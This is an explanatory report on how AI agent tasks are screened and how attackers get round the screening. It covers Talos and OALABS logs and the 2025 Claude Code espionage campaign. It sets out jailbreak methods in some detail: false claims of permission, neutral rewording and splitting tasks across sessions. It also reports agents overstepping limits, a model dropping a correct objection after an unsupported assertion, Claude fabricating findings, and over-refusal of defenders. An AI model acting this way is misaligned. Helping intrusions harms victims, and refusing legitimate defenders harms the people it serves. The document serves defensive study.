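# Gaps Between Declared Intent and Executed Conduct in Screened AI Agent Tasks

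## How agent tasks are screened and where intent and conduct diverge

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a shell, a web browser, an email account or a database. Companies use agents to write software, handle correspondence and probe their own networks for weaknesses. People who want to steal data or break into systems can use the same abilities, so providers screen agent tasks. Some of this screening happens before the agent acts and relies on what the user says the task is for, but any harm comes later, from what the agent does. The cause of a mismatch between declared intent and executed conduct matters because a check that catches one kind of mismatch can be useless against another.

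### An agent run and the points where checks can sit

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model run in a loop. The user sends a request, and the model responds with either text or a tool call, which is one action such as a database query or a shell command. The tool's output joins the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation before producing the next text or tool call. This repeats until the model stops. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and results is the run's trajectory.

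Checks can happen at five points around this loop. The provider can decide whether to approve an account, and for what uses. A classifier can read the opening request before the model starts work. Software can pause each tool call, inspect the action and its arguments, and allow or refuse it. A person or a second model can read the finished run. Finally, the provider can review a user's history across many runs for patterns that don't appear in any single run.

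Commercial toolkits screen the middle of a run at more points. Microsoft's Foundry service supports checks on the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output, though both tool checks are still in preview. A separate Microsoft specification for governing agents at run time has eight such points, and a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate at each. OpenAI advises programmers to block disallowed requests at the input, check arguments and results around each tool call, and ask a human before side effects such as cancellations, edits or shell commands.

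OpenAI has also reviewed its own staff's coding agents after their sessions ended. The system described by Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* looked for behaviour inconsistent with the user's intent or with company rules, and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers. Reviewers at that point have the most evidence but the least power to intervene and, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall data that has already left.

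Objective-level screening judges the request, or the user's declared use, separately from the actions that follow. It includes account approval and the check on the opening request. Trajectory-level screening judges the agent's conduct from its actions so far, and can take place before each action, during the run or after it. A user's history can inform either kind, since past requests are further evidence about objectives and past tool calls are further evidence about conduct.

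### What providers vet at the start

OpenAI no longer vets the declared uses of ordinary customers. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when OpenAI dropped the requirement and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring for violations. OpenAI still reviews proposed uses for exceptions, such as national security and law enforcement work, and considers the partner, the use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments.

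The general rules apply to everyone, but many depend on facts that a request does not contain. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner" but permits this work with authorisation. The policy also makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* includes the example of an agent that logs into another person's account with stored credentials and without authorisation. The login itself would not show whether the account's owner had agreed. OpenAI makes the same point about the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a repair or an attack.

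Cybersecurity is the field where providers have gone back to vetting declared uses, because they want to give defenders more help than they would give a stranger. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work. The Red tier, open only to organisations, adds specialised models for authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses) and for developing exploits. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, the workflows they want to support and the workspace they will use. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly.

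OpenAI's participant terms make the declaration contractually binding. A customer warrants that the application is true, must report material changes, and commits a material breach by giving false or misleading information. The terms allow access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes".

Approval can greatly increase how often a model completes security tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's strongest models, compares the older GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Daybreak Blue. With it, completion of tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit rose from 5% to 90%, and completion of red-teaming tasks, in which the model plays the attacker, rose from 8% to 66%. The programme is meant to provide these gains, but someone who lied successfully to get approval would obtain them too.

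Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations, who verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to controls such as multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is limited to organisations, with at most 75 users, and requires more evidence. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. An established testing firm can instead qualify with a professional credential, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a disclosed vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access, which covers critical systems such as power grids. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent", though this last rule applies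 only to users who state their intent.

### What providers watch afterwards

OpenAI runs two monitoring systems on Astra that apply different standards. The misuse monitor looks for forbidden help with biological, chemical or cyber harm. A fast classifier picks out conversations on those topics, then a reasoning model places each response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. The misalignment monitor looks for an agent acting outside the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without authorisation. It reads the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. Because this monitor runs alongside the agent, OpenAI accepts that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

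The misalignment monitor's coverage depends on how the customer connects. OpenAI does not apply it in the Chat Completions interface, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through the newer Responses interface have no persistent identifier, so the system cannot join them into one trajectory or pause the conversation automatically.

OpenAI checks accounts for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, and can restrict, suspend or ban the user. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that does not label its end users individually risks temporarily losing access for its whole organisation. OpenAI also uses user reports and human review of flagged content, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

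Anthropic describes its monitoring in less detail. Its policy mentions detection, real-time blocking and penalties up to termination. Anthropic requires members of the verification programme to accept data retention, with some exemptions, so that it can monitor for cyber misuse. By default, people review automated safety flags. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional mode in which a classifier checks riskier actions against the user's authorisation before they run.

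Neither company describes comparing individual runs with the work the applicant declared. OpenAI's misuse monitor uses a general taxonomy and its misalignment monitor uses the user's instructions in the conversation, but neither uses the application form. In its developer documentation, OpenAI states that trusted access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope", and it tells customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to review each proposed tool call against the approved scope. This is sound advice for an honest customer, but it leaves a dishonest one to check its own conduct.

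The companies also don't say how far back an account's history goes, what the exact thresholds for enforcement are, or whether the person who reviews a flag can see the original application. This is only weak evidence that safeguards are missing, since OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards private to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the extra information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

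### Who causes the gap

In intent laundering, a user makes a harmful task look legitimate by wording it neutrally or giving a false justification. The operators of a 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, for example, presented their intrusions as defensive testing. The deception is in the user's stated intent, and the agent does exactly what the user asked, so a monitor that compares actions with instructions will find no mismatch.

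A user can also split the aim, which is decomposition. Pramod and colleagues define it formally. Let h be a harmful intent and let q₁, …, qₖ be a sequence of requests. The sequence is a decomposition attack on h if

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k,

where "⊨" means "suffices to accomplish". Together the requests achieve the harm, and no single one does.

The second condition makes screening difficult. If each qᵢ is also something that honest users often ask for, a filter that reads one request at a time must either pass the whole attack or refuse those users too, however accurate it is. The definition excludes only a qᵢ that achieves h by itself, so a step may still be objectionable on other grounds. A filter may catch an attack that contains such a step, but an attack in which every step looks innocent is harder to catch.

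OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". A monitor of a single run would capture only some of those steps, even with a complete view of that run.

In drift, the user is honest but the agent departs from the goal or limits it was given. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes several causes. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. A mistaken agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. A misaligned agent would be pursuing a goal of its own. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, which more thorough vetting of the engineer would not have prevented.

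Prompt injection is a fourth source of divergence. A third party plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The user has declared the task truthfully. The attacker may have no account with the provider, in which case the access programmes cannot vet them.

The sources can combine. A user may split a task and give a false explanation for each piece, and an injected instruction may exploit an agent that already tends to overreach.

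### One task under both kinds of screening

An agent might read a customer table, reformat it as a spreadsheet and upload the file. Many offices do this every week, but the same three actions are also enough to steal the data.

| Cause | What the user asks | Where the file goes | The fact that decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (routine work) | Send the table to our mailing contractor | The contractor's server | The company has agreed to share the data |
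| User disguises | Send the table to our mailing contractor | A server the user controls | No such contractor exists |
| User splits | Three requests on three days, one for each action | A server the user controls | The requests serve one plan |
| Agent drifts | Put the table in our internal storage | A public file-sharing site, after the internal upload failed | The user never agreed to that site |
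| Third party injects | Reformat the table | An address planted in a customer's comment field | The user never asked for an upload |

Objective-level screening can use only the second column, where every entry is ordinary office work. A classifier that refused the disguised request would also refuse the routine one, since the words are identical. An access programme might do better by establishing who the user is, though a dishonest employee of a real company would pass.

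Trajectory-level screening does show the destination, but only from the third action onwards. Reading and reformatting look the same in every row. In the drifting and injected versions, comparing the upload with the user's request is enough, because the user asked for internal storage, or for no upload at all. The split version needs a stateful monitor, which uses information from earlier sessions, because on the third day the agent only uploads an existing file.

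The disguised version is the hardest to detect because its trajectory differs from the routine one only in an address, and an unfamiliar address might well belong to a new contractor. A signed agreement, a manager's approval or a list of permitted destinations would settle the question, but all of these lie outside the run. Without such records, a monitor can't reliably tell the two versions apart, however closely it reads the actions. The check also has to happen before the upload, since a later check can only document the loss.

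### How to measure a monitor

Most monitors in this field produce a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the monitor raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but also disrupts more honest work. Three measures describe this tradeoff.

Recall is the share of harmful runs that a monitor flags. A monitor that flags 90 of 100 harmful runs has a recall of 90%. Recall means little on its own, since a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%.

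The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags or blocks. Deployers can interrupt only a small part of their legitimate traffic, so Pramod and colleagues report recall with this rate held below 10%.

AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on prompt injection, while monitors that judged the conversation's content scored only 0.52 on prompt injection.

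A monitor that scores well on a benchmark can still perform poorly in deployment, because harmful runs are common in test sets and rare in real traffic. If 100 of a million runs are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will catch 90 of them but also flag 9,999 harmless runs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Reviewers must then decide which of the roughly 10,000 flagged users stated their intent truthfully.

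## Intent laundering in attackers' recovered prompt logs

Reviewers at AI companies rarely find out whether a flagged user told the truth. An attacker's recovered files can help settle the question, because they may include target lists, stolen data and finished tools as well as the conversation in which the user explained what the work was for. Several such collections surfaced in 2026. Researchers can use them to trace how a model judged a false purpose and when during the work its judgement changed.

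### How Cisco Talos obtained the logs

Coding agents store records of their sessions on the computer where they run. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, describes records the group gathered from machines that attackers had used with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online through lapses in their own security, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

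Some of the records contain long conversations. For one operation that harvested passwords and access keys, the researchers found no conversation, so they worked from the tools, their output, and the standing instructions the operator had written for the agent.

Cisco Talos sorted the activity into three groups: writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations such as fraud, and looking for vulnerabilities. The vulnerability group includes honest work, since many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, and others commission penetration tests. The researchers often found it hard to tell whether a user in this group had a client or had invented one to persuade the model, even though they could read the sessions afterwards and take their time.

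The study gives neither the number of sessions nor the number of refusals, so nobody can calculate from it how often a false claim succeeds. The sample also leans towards attackers who carelessly exposed their files and got far enough to leave something worth finding. Users who gave up after the first refusal leave little behind, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Careful attackers, who may use subtler methods, are missing too. The logs can still show that a particular false claim was enough to get the work done in a particular session.

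### What the attackers told the models

Attackers usually told the model that they had permission. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate trickery in the logs. Claiming to own the target was among the most common approaches, and attackers often didn't have to provide proof. Calling the work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest on purpose-built systems) also got models to find and exploit vulnerabilities. One fraud operator saved a general statement of permission in the model's memory, so it applied to every later session.

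One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, but the targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that stream surveillance cameras. Over two sessions, the agent took more than 4,200 actions, found recordings it could open without an account, and built a player for them. Contest organisers supply the systems to attack, so the address of a working camera service was evidence against the operator's description as soon as it appeared in a tool call.

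Models were also inconsistent between sessions. A Brazilian Portuguese-speaking tester left 64 sessions of work that looked at least partly legitimate. In one, the model refused to run an exploit against a production website and asked for written authorisation. In others, a few words such as "it's my own site" preceded active attacks, including password guessing. The tester acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the target, but later had the agent test passwords against it.

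Neutral wording was most prominent in Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions autonomously from initial reconnaissance onwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that Oasis Security analysed the toolkit, as did Cisco Talos. The operators described each job in innocuous terms and divided campaigns among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted, and concluded that the operators had compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. Other attackers spread risky work over several sessions and files. Because Hephaestus combined neutral wording with splitting, the contribution of each can't be determined from its logs. Measuring the effect of splitting requires controlled tests such as the DeCompBench benchmark.

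In June 2026 the research group OALABS analysed more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions recovered from a hacked server. The server's owner had found the intruder's working directory and copied it. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the attacker framed every request as part of an authorised red-team exercise. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, or about one for every hundred sessions. The attacker got round most of them by rewording the request, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). One person's sessions can't give a rate for attackers in general, and the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were already at least a generation old. The count still makes it harder to dismiss the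 Talos cases as a few lucky attempts.

A third set of logs concerns Russian-speaking hackers who used Cursor in attacks on seven companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, they repeatedly said they were carrying out a legitimate security test, and the agent at one point accepted this, reasoning that the work was lawful because it was happening in a test environment.

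Experiments can isolate this effect by keeping the action the same and changing only the claim. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) added an unsupported statement of authorisation to unsafe agent actions, and the average approval rate of nine fairly small monitor models rose from 53.0% to 73.5%.

### A bulk-mail operation: a correct objection withdrawn

In five of the sessions Cisco Talos recovered, the operator was building a bulk-mail platform for tens of millions of addresses. The operator described the job as list "scrubbing", which usually means removing dead addresses from a company's own mailing list. This system sent real messages to old addresses, some apparently from other companies' customer lists, and treated each successful delivery as proof that somebody still used the mailbox. The messages told recipients about changes at Tubely, a social site, and several subject lines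 referred to "your account".

When the operator brought up legality, the model's first answer was good. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and distinguished cleaning a company's own list, whose members had agreed to receive mail, from writing to people in unrelated datasets. It noted that one dataset held BigBasket users, who had never signed up for Tubely, and that a subject line about an account implied a relationship that might not exist.

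The operator then argued about the law. The model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, that the US statute on commercial email still prohibits deceptive headers and that these people might have no account.

The operator next claimed, without evidence, that Tubely had once had about 50 million users. The model then concluded that the recipients were Tubely users, that the subject lines were therefore accurate, and that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested an explanation for the awkward dataset names that the operator had never given, which was that an internal team had merely labelled its export files that way.

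The files did not change between the model's first answer and its last. The model had found the problem by examining the data, then treated one sentence from the operator, who had a stake in the answer, as stronger evidence than the data. Earlier in the same material, the operator had described the datasets as separate third-party audiences, so comparing his two statements would have exposed the contradiction.

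The claim may have been partly true. Registration records connect the operator to Tubely, which existed between 2009 and 2011. But people writing about the site at the time complained that it asked new members for their email passwords and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. The model accepted a statement about ownership as an answer to whether people had consented. Even if the operator had run Tubely, that would not show where these addresses came from, and people could have been in its database without agreeing to anything.

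A second model monitoring such a run would miss the earlier objection if it read only the last exchange, where the agent and the user agree and the dataset names have a tidy explanation. One remedy would be a rule that an assertion without evidence can't cancel an objection based on the files. An honest company with oddly named exports would then have to provide evidence such as its sign-up records, which seems a modest requirement before mailing millions of people.

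Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, observed a similar reversal on a small scale. They told five models that the user was one of the model's developers, and all five rejected the claim. When asked to verify it, three wrote a quiz, graded the answers themselves and accepted the user as a developer without any outside evidence. This acceptance did not loosen the permissions that Abbas and Xu tested. In the bulk-mail case, however, the model's change of view had consequences because the model was also the project's main programmer, and the same judgement governed what it would build.

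### A denial-of-service tool: an objection after delivery

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. The user in this case seemed to know little about programming. They claimed to have developed protection for home networks against such attacks and wanted to stress-test it. The model asked about the targets, accepted the answers and started work.

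Even at this stage, the user gave a weak hint of malicious intent by calling the tests "attacks", which Cisco Talos points out most stress testers don't do. But people do test their own defences, and a tool that generates heavy traffic looks much the same whoever ordered it.

Stronger evidence appeared only after the model had built the tool. The user complained that bots were not connecting properly, mentioned Android televisions, and asked the model to remove the authentication. The model objected, more strongly as the conversation went on. The user replied that the devices were the user's own virtual machines and that the addresses only simulated real traffic. By then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model kept resisting, but it had already supplied the basic functions.

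Here the model was right to become suspicious and, unlike in the bulk-mail case, it remained so. But it had already handed over working code because it had judged the purpose at the start, when the user's story was the only evidence.

In the OALABS logs, too, most of the policy blocks came after the agent had broken in and copied the data. Help Net Security reports that they came when the attacker asked what the stolen data was worth, and that the models often recognised that a genuine red-team exercise would have no reason to sell it.

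The model's late objections in the denial-of-service case still hindered the user, who could not repair the tool alone and had to constantly coax the model to continue. According to Cisco Talos, the user might earn money from attacks if the model could be made to comply. A more skilled attacker would have needed less help after the model first delivered the tool, so objections at the same point would have hindered them less.

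Refusing to write any traffic generator would have stopped this user at the outset, but also every honest tester. Another option is to make delivery depend on a checkable fact, for example by limiting the tool to a server where the user has placed an agreed file. The model did ask about targets, but the user's answers were as unverified as the rest of the story.

### Safety tests that depend on overt wording

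Recovered logs can't show how much an attacker's wording matters, because nobody can rerun the session with the purpose stated openly. Golchin and Wetter (2026), two researchers at the data company Labelbox, made that comparison on test questions in *Intent Laundering*. The paper gave the practice its name, which refers to removing the language that would reveal a harmful request's aim while keeping the aim itself. False claims of permission, the most common method in the Talos logs, hide an aim in a different way, and the study was not designed to measure them.

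Intent laundering began with an audit of AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that developers and academics use to measure how reliably a model refuses. Golchin and Wetter argue that these requests openly state intent that real attackers conceal, and that they repeatedly use phrases such as "without getting caught".

The researchers then looked for near-copies. They used a language model to convert each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and computed how similar each pair was, with 1 as a perfect match. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

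| Measure | Safety set | Mathematics sample of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: unique at 0.85 | about 11% | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench: duplicated at 0.85 | 16% | 3.5% |

At the stricter threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were still near-identical to another, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. HarmBench had far less duplication. Requests that share a stock opening score as similar even when their topics differ, which may inflate the figures at 0.85, but shared openings are a poor explanation for matches at 0.99.

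Duplication makes a refusal rate look more informative than it is. A model that refuses one request in a cluster of similar requests will probably refuse the others, so 520 refusals may represent far fewer independent tests. Golchin and Wetter merged requests above 0.9 similarity for their own experiment, which left 207 from AdvBench.

Mean attack success on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54% across ten models when requests were reworded to remove overt language but keep their aim. An answer to a reworded request counted as a success only if it was both harmful and usable in practice, which guards against counting vague replies. GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and graded the answers, so the same blind spot could affect both steps, although the researchers also compared its grades with human ones. The tested models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, are well behind those on sale at the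 end of 2026.

Each of these was a single chat request, and the harm was in the text of the answer. An agent that receives a reworded request still has to contact servers, open files and send data somewhere, and each step can reveal what the wording concealed, as the televisions did in the denial-of-service case. The 87.54% figure therefore can't be applied to agent tasks, where the rate could be higher or lower. It does make a high refusal rate on AdvBench weaker evidence that a model is safe in use. A model can reach a high rate by refusing requests that state a criminal purpose, but a user who claims to own the target states no such purpose.

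### Honest users who say the same things

Distrusting anyone who claims permission would also affect a great many people who have it. Cisco Talos found some of them in its own collection. One workspace belonged to what appeared to be a genuine researcher on a private programme at Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others. The instructions listed the hosts the researcher could test, the domains that were off limits and the kinds of test that were forbidden. The agent cooperated throughout and helped produce more than 40 findings.

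An attacker could write such a list too, but unlike "I'm allowed to do this", it commits the user to specific limits. A monitor can compare each tool call with the list, and a request to a host outside it breaks those limits whether or not the programme exists.

Models sometimes asked for this kind of detail. When a less convincing user wanted to test a company's systems, the model cited US computer-crime law and asked for the address of a bounty programme or a written scope. At other times, the user only had to repeat the words "bug bounty" for the model to resume work.

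OALABS doubts that even people can make the distinction. Its researchers write that often the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report". An agent's tool calls don't show who is paying. The researchers ran into multiple policy violations themselves while using Claude to build a program for reading the attacker's logs, compared with the attacker's ten in more than 1,000 sessions. The two cases involve different kinds of work and perhaps different models, but they help explain why the group opposes stricter refusals.

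*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models from 2024 refused legitimate requests from defenders. Its 2,390 prompts came from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague and unhelpful answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis.

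Models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who said they were authorised, against 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation and tried the same tasks again, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the gap was probably not due only to those students asking for more sensitive things. The attackers' logs showed the reverse pattern, though the models in the student study were older, and the students sent single messages while the attackers could argue and rephrase. In both settings, the model couldn't check the claim, and its response depended on the wording. The same policy can therefore refuse an honest student who mentions permission and admit an attacker who insists on having it.

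More recently, in July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting real attack commands to commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run themselves.

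Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, published three weeks after the study of the logs, uses this incident to argue that safeguards hinder defenders but not attackers. It says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay and reports finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

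The claim that attackers face no penalty is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the denial-of-service user struggled to get each repair. Another attacker argued with a model for a long time before switching to an uncensored one, which did the job. Switching let that attacker escape a real penalty, and Cisco Talos now recommends much the same approach to defenders, advising them to measure how often their model refuses and keep a less restricted one in reserve. If both attackers and defenders switch, the original model's provider can no longer see what either is doing.

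Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models "are in a tough spot" because they must also serve professional researchers. He told IT Brew (*What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*) that he found it hard to see how to support those researchers while keeping criminals out. He advised companies to keep their agents' prompts and responses so they can at least reconstruct what happened.

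OpenAI and Anthropic run access programmes that vet the person, which makes the decision to allow a request depend less on its wording. However, someone who steals a vetted user's access can benefit from that vetting. The attacker in the OALABS case worked from a Claude installation stolen from a software developer, and some of the attackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using compromised company accounts.

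Genuine credentials don't rule out malicious intent either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), whose cases were chosen for their novelty, describes an intruder who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into and extorted. If so, the bounty platform could have confirmed that both companies had paid him as a researcher, and only what he did with his access would have distinguished his research from his extortion.

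## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Some of the attackers in the recovered logs both lied about their purpose and divided up the work, as a much larger operation had already done in 2025. In mid-September of that year, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code and traced it to a group that was using the agent to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, was Chinese and state-sponsored. It targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

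### How the operators organised the work

Instead of typing each instruction to Claude, the operators built a framework, a program that took the name of a target and assigned tasks to many instances of Claude Code, each with its own conversation. The framework recorded progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and collected the results. It also connected Claude to security tools, most of them open-source programs that honest testers also use. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human effort.

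Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the operators gave it a false account of the work. They claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic's summary post says instead that they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Both may be true of different sessions. The difference matters for screening because a provider can try to verify where a user works, but a role assigned to the model includes no claim about the user to verify.

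The campaign then went through six phases.

| Phase | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setup | Very little | Chose the targets and supplied the false role |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the results |
| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, prepared a method of entry, tested it and wrote a report | Approved the break-in |
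| 4. Spreading | Collected credentials and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the whole attack | No reported role |

People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, and made them quickly. In one example from Anthropic, the agent spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, the agent spent two to six hours on a database and a person five to twenty minutes.

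The second example also shows how much the agent could do between approvals. By the time a person reviewed the results, the agent had already created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the data, so the reviewer only had to decide which data to keep.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had good reason to check its work.

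### How the false role and the division of work combined

Security staff scan networks and test passwords every day, so a Claude instance that received only one such task had little reason to refuse it. Anthropic writes that each task looked legitimate when judged alone.

The later tasks are harder to see as innocent, even in isolation. Breaking into a system, adding a hidden account and copying a table of users are all harmful unless the system's owner has agreed to them. The attackers' false role, rather than the splitting of the campaign into pieces, made these tasks seem innocent by implying that a client had given permission.

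The role would have been harder to believe if the whole campaign had run in one long conversation, because the context would have included dozens of unrelated targets, some of them government agencies, and stolen data sorted for use in espionage. The operators avoided this by spreading the work over many accounts. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that separate instances handled parts of the attacks on different targets, and that the parts often seemed benign until somebody put them together (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

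The campaign fits the formal definition of decomposition, but detecting that one target had not consented would have been enough for a filter to stop the break-ins, even if it could not detect the whole aim.

Anthropic's account also leaves some doubt about how well the division worked. The company writes that the instances lacked the broader malicious context, but also that Claude kept its working context across sessions lasting several days, ranked stolen data by intelligence value and documented the attack's complete progression. The instances that wrote those records must have had information about much of the campaign. A genuine tester also has no obvious reason to rank a client's secrets by their value to an intelligence service. The division probably hid the plan better from the instances that did the early scanning than from those that handled the stolen data. Anthropic does not say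 whether any of the latter objected.

### What gave the campaign away

Anthropic has only partly explained how it detected the campaign. It wrote in its report that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company runs several detection systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are patterns security teams write to recognise malicious material. One of these systems prompted an immediate human investigation, but Graham did not say which.

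A classifier or pattern rule can fire on a single request, while "sustained" suggests that something built up over time. Both can be true, because a detector that examines requests one at a time, without comparing them, is more likely to fire at least once as an attack goes on. If a rule catches one malicious request in a thousand and each request is an independent chance, the probability of at least one alert in n malicious requests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 63% after a thousand.

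The volume and pace of requests were unusual. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) Far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggests that the agent was processing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Anthropic presents these patterns as evidence of the agent's autonomy, but does not say that they first alerted it to the campaign.

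Patterns across accounts seem to have helped mostly after Anthropic had begun investigating. Its investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. The operators had routed their traffic through a network that concealed its origin, but features of that network helped Anthropic identify them. Their habits also helped, since they kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. The public record does not show that these patterns alone would have exposed the campaign.

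According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. That is quick for an espionage investigation but slow compared with the agent, which needed three to ten hours in total for the two examples above, getting into a system and emptying a database. The operators had time to finish several intrusions, and Anthropic found evidence that they had passed lasting access to other teams. The company does not say how much of this happened before the first alert and how much during the ten-day investigation. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them but could not close hidden accounts on victims' servers, so victims depended on Anthropic's notifications and their own security staff to do that.

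### Doubts about the report

Anthropic published no prompts or session records from the campaign, so nobody outside the company can check what information an instance had when it agreed to a task. By contrast, readers of the Talos study can follow some of the conversations in which a model reversed a decision. Anthropic also did not name the victims, give the number of accounts or say how often Claude refused.

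Security researchers complained most that the report lacked indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can use to check whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and detections for them already existed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that organisations could not use the report to find out whether they had been victims. Klein replied, in CyberScoop, that Anthropic had given indicators to companies and research labs it had sharing agreements with, but did not want to release them publicly. His reply answers the charge that the company kept the evidence to itself, but the sharing did not help organisations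 that had no such agreement and had received no warning.

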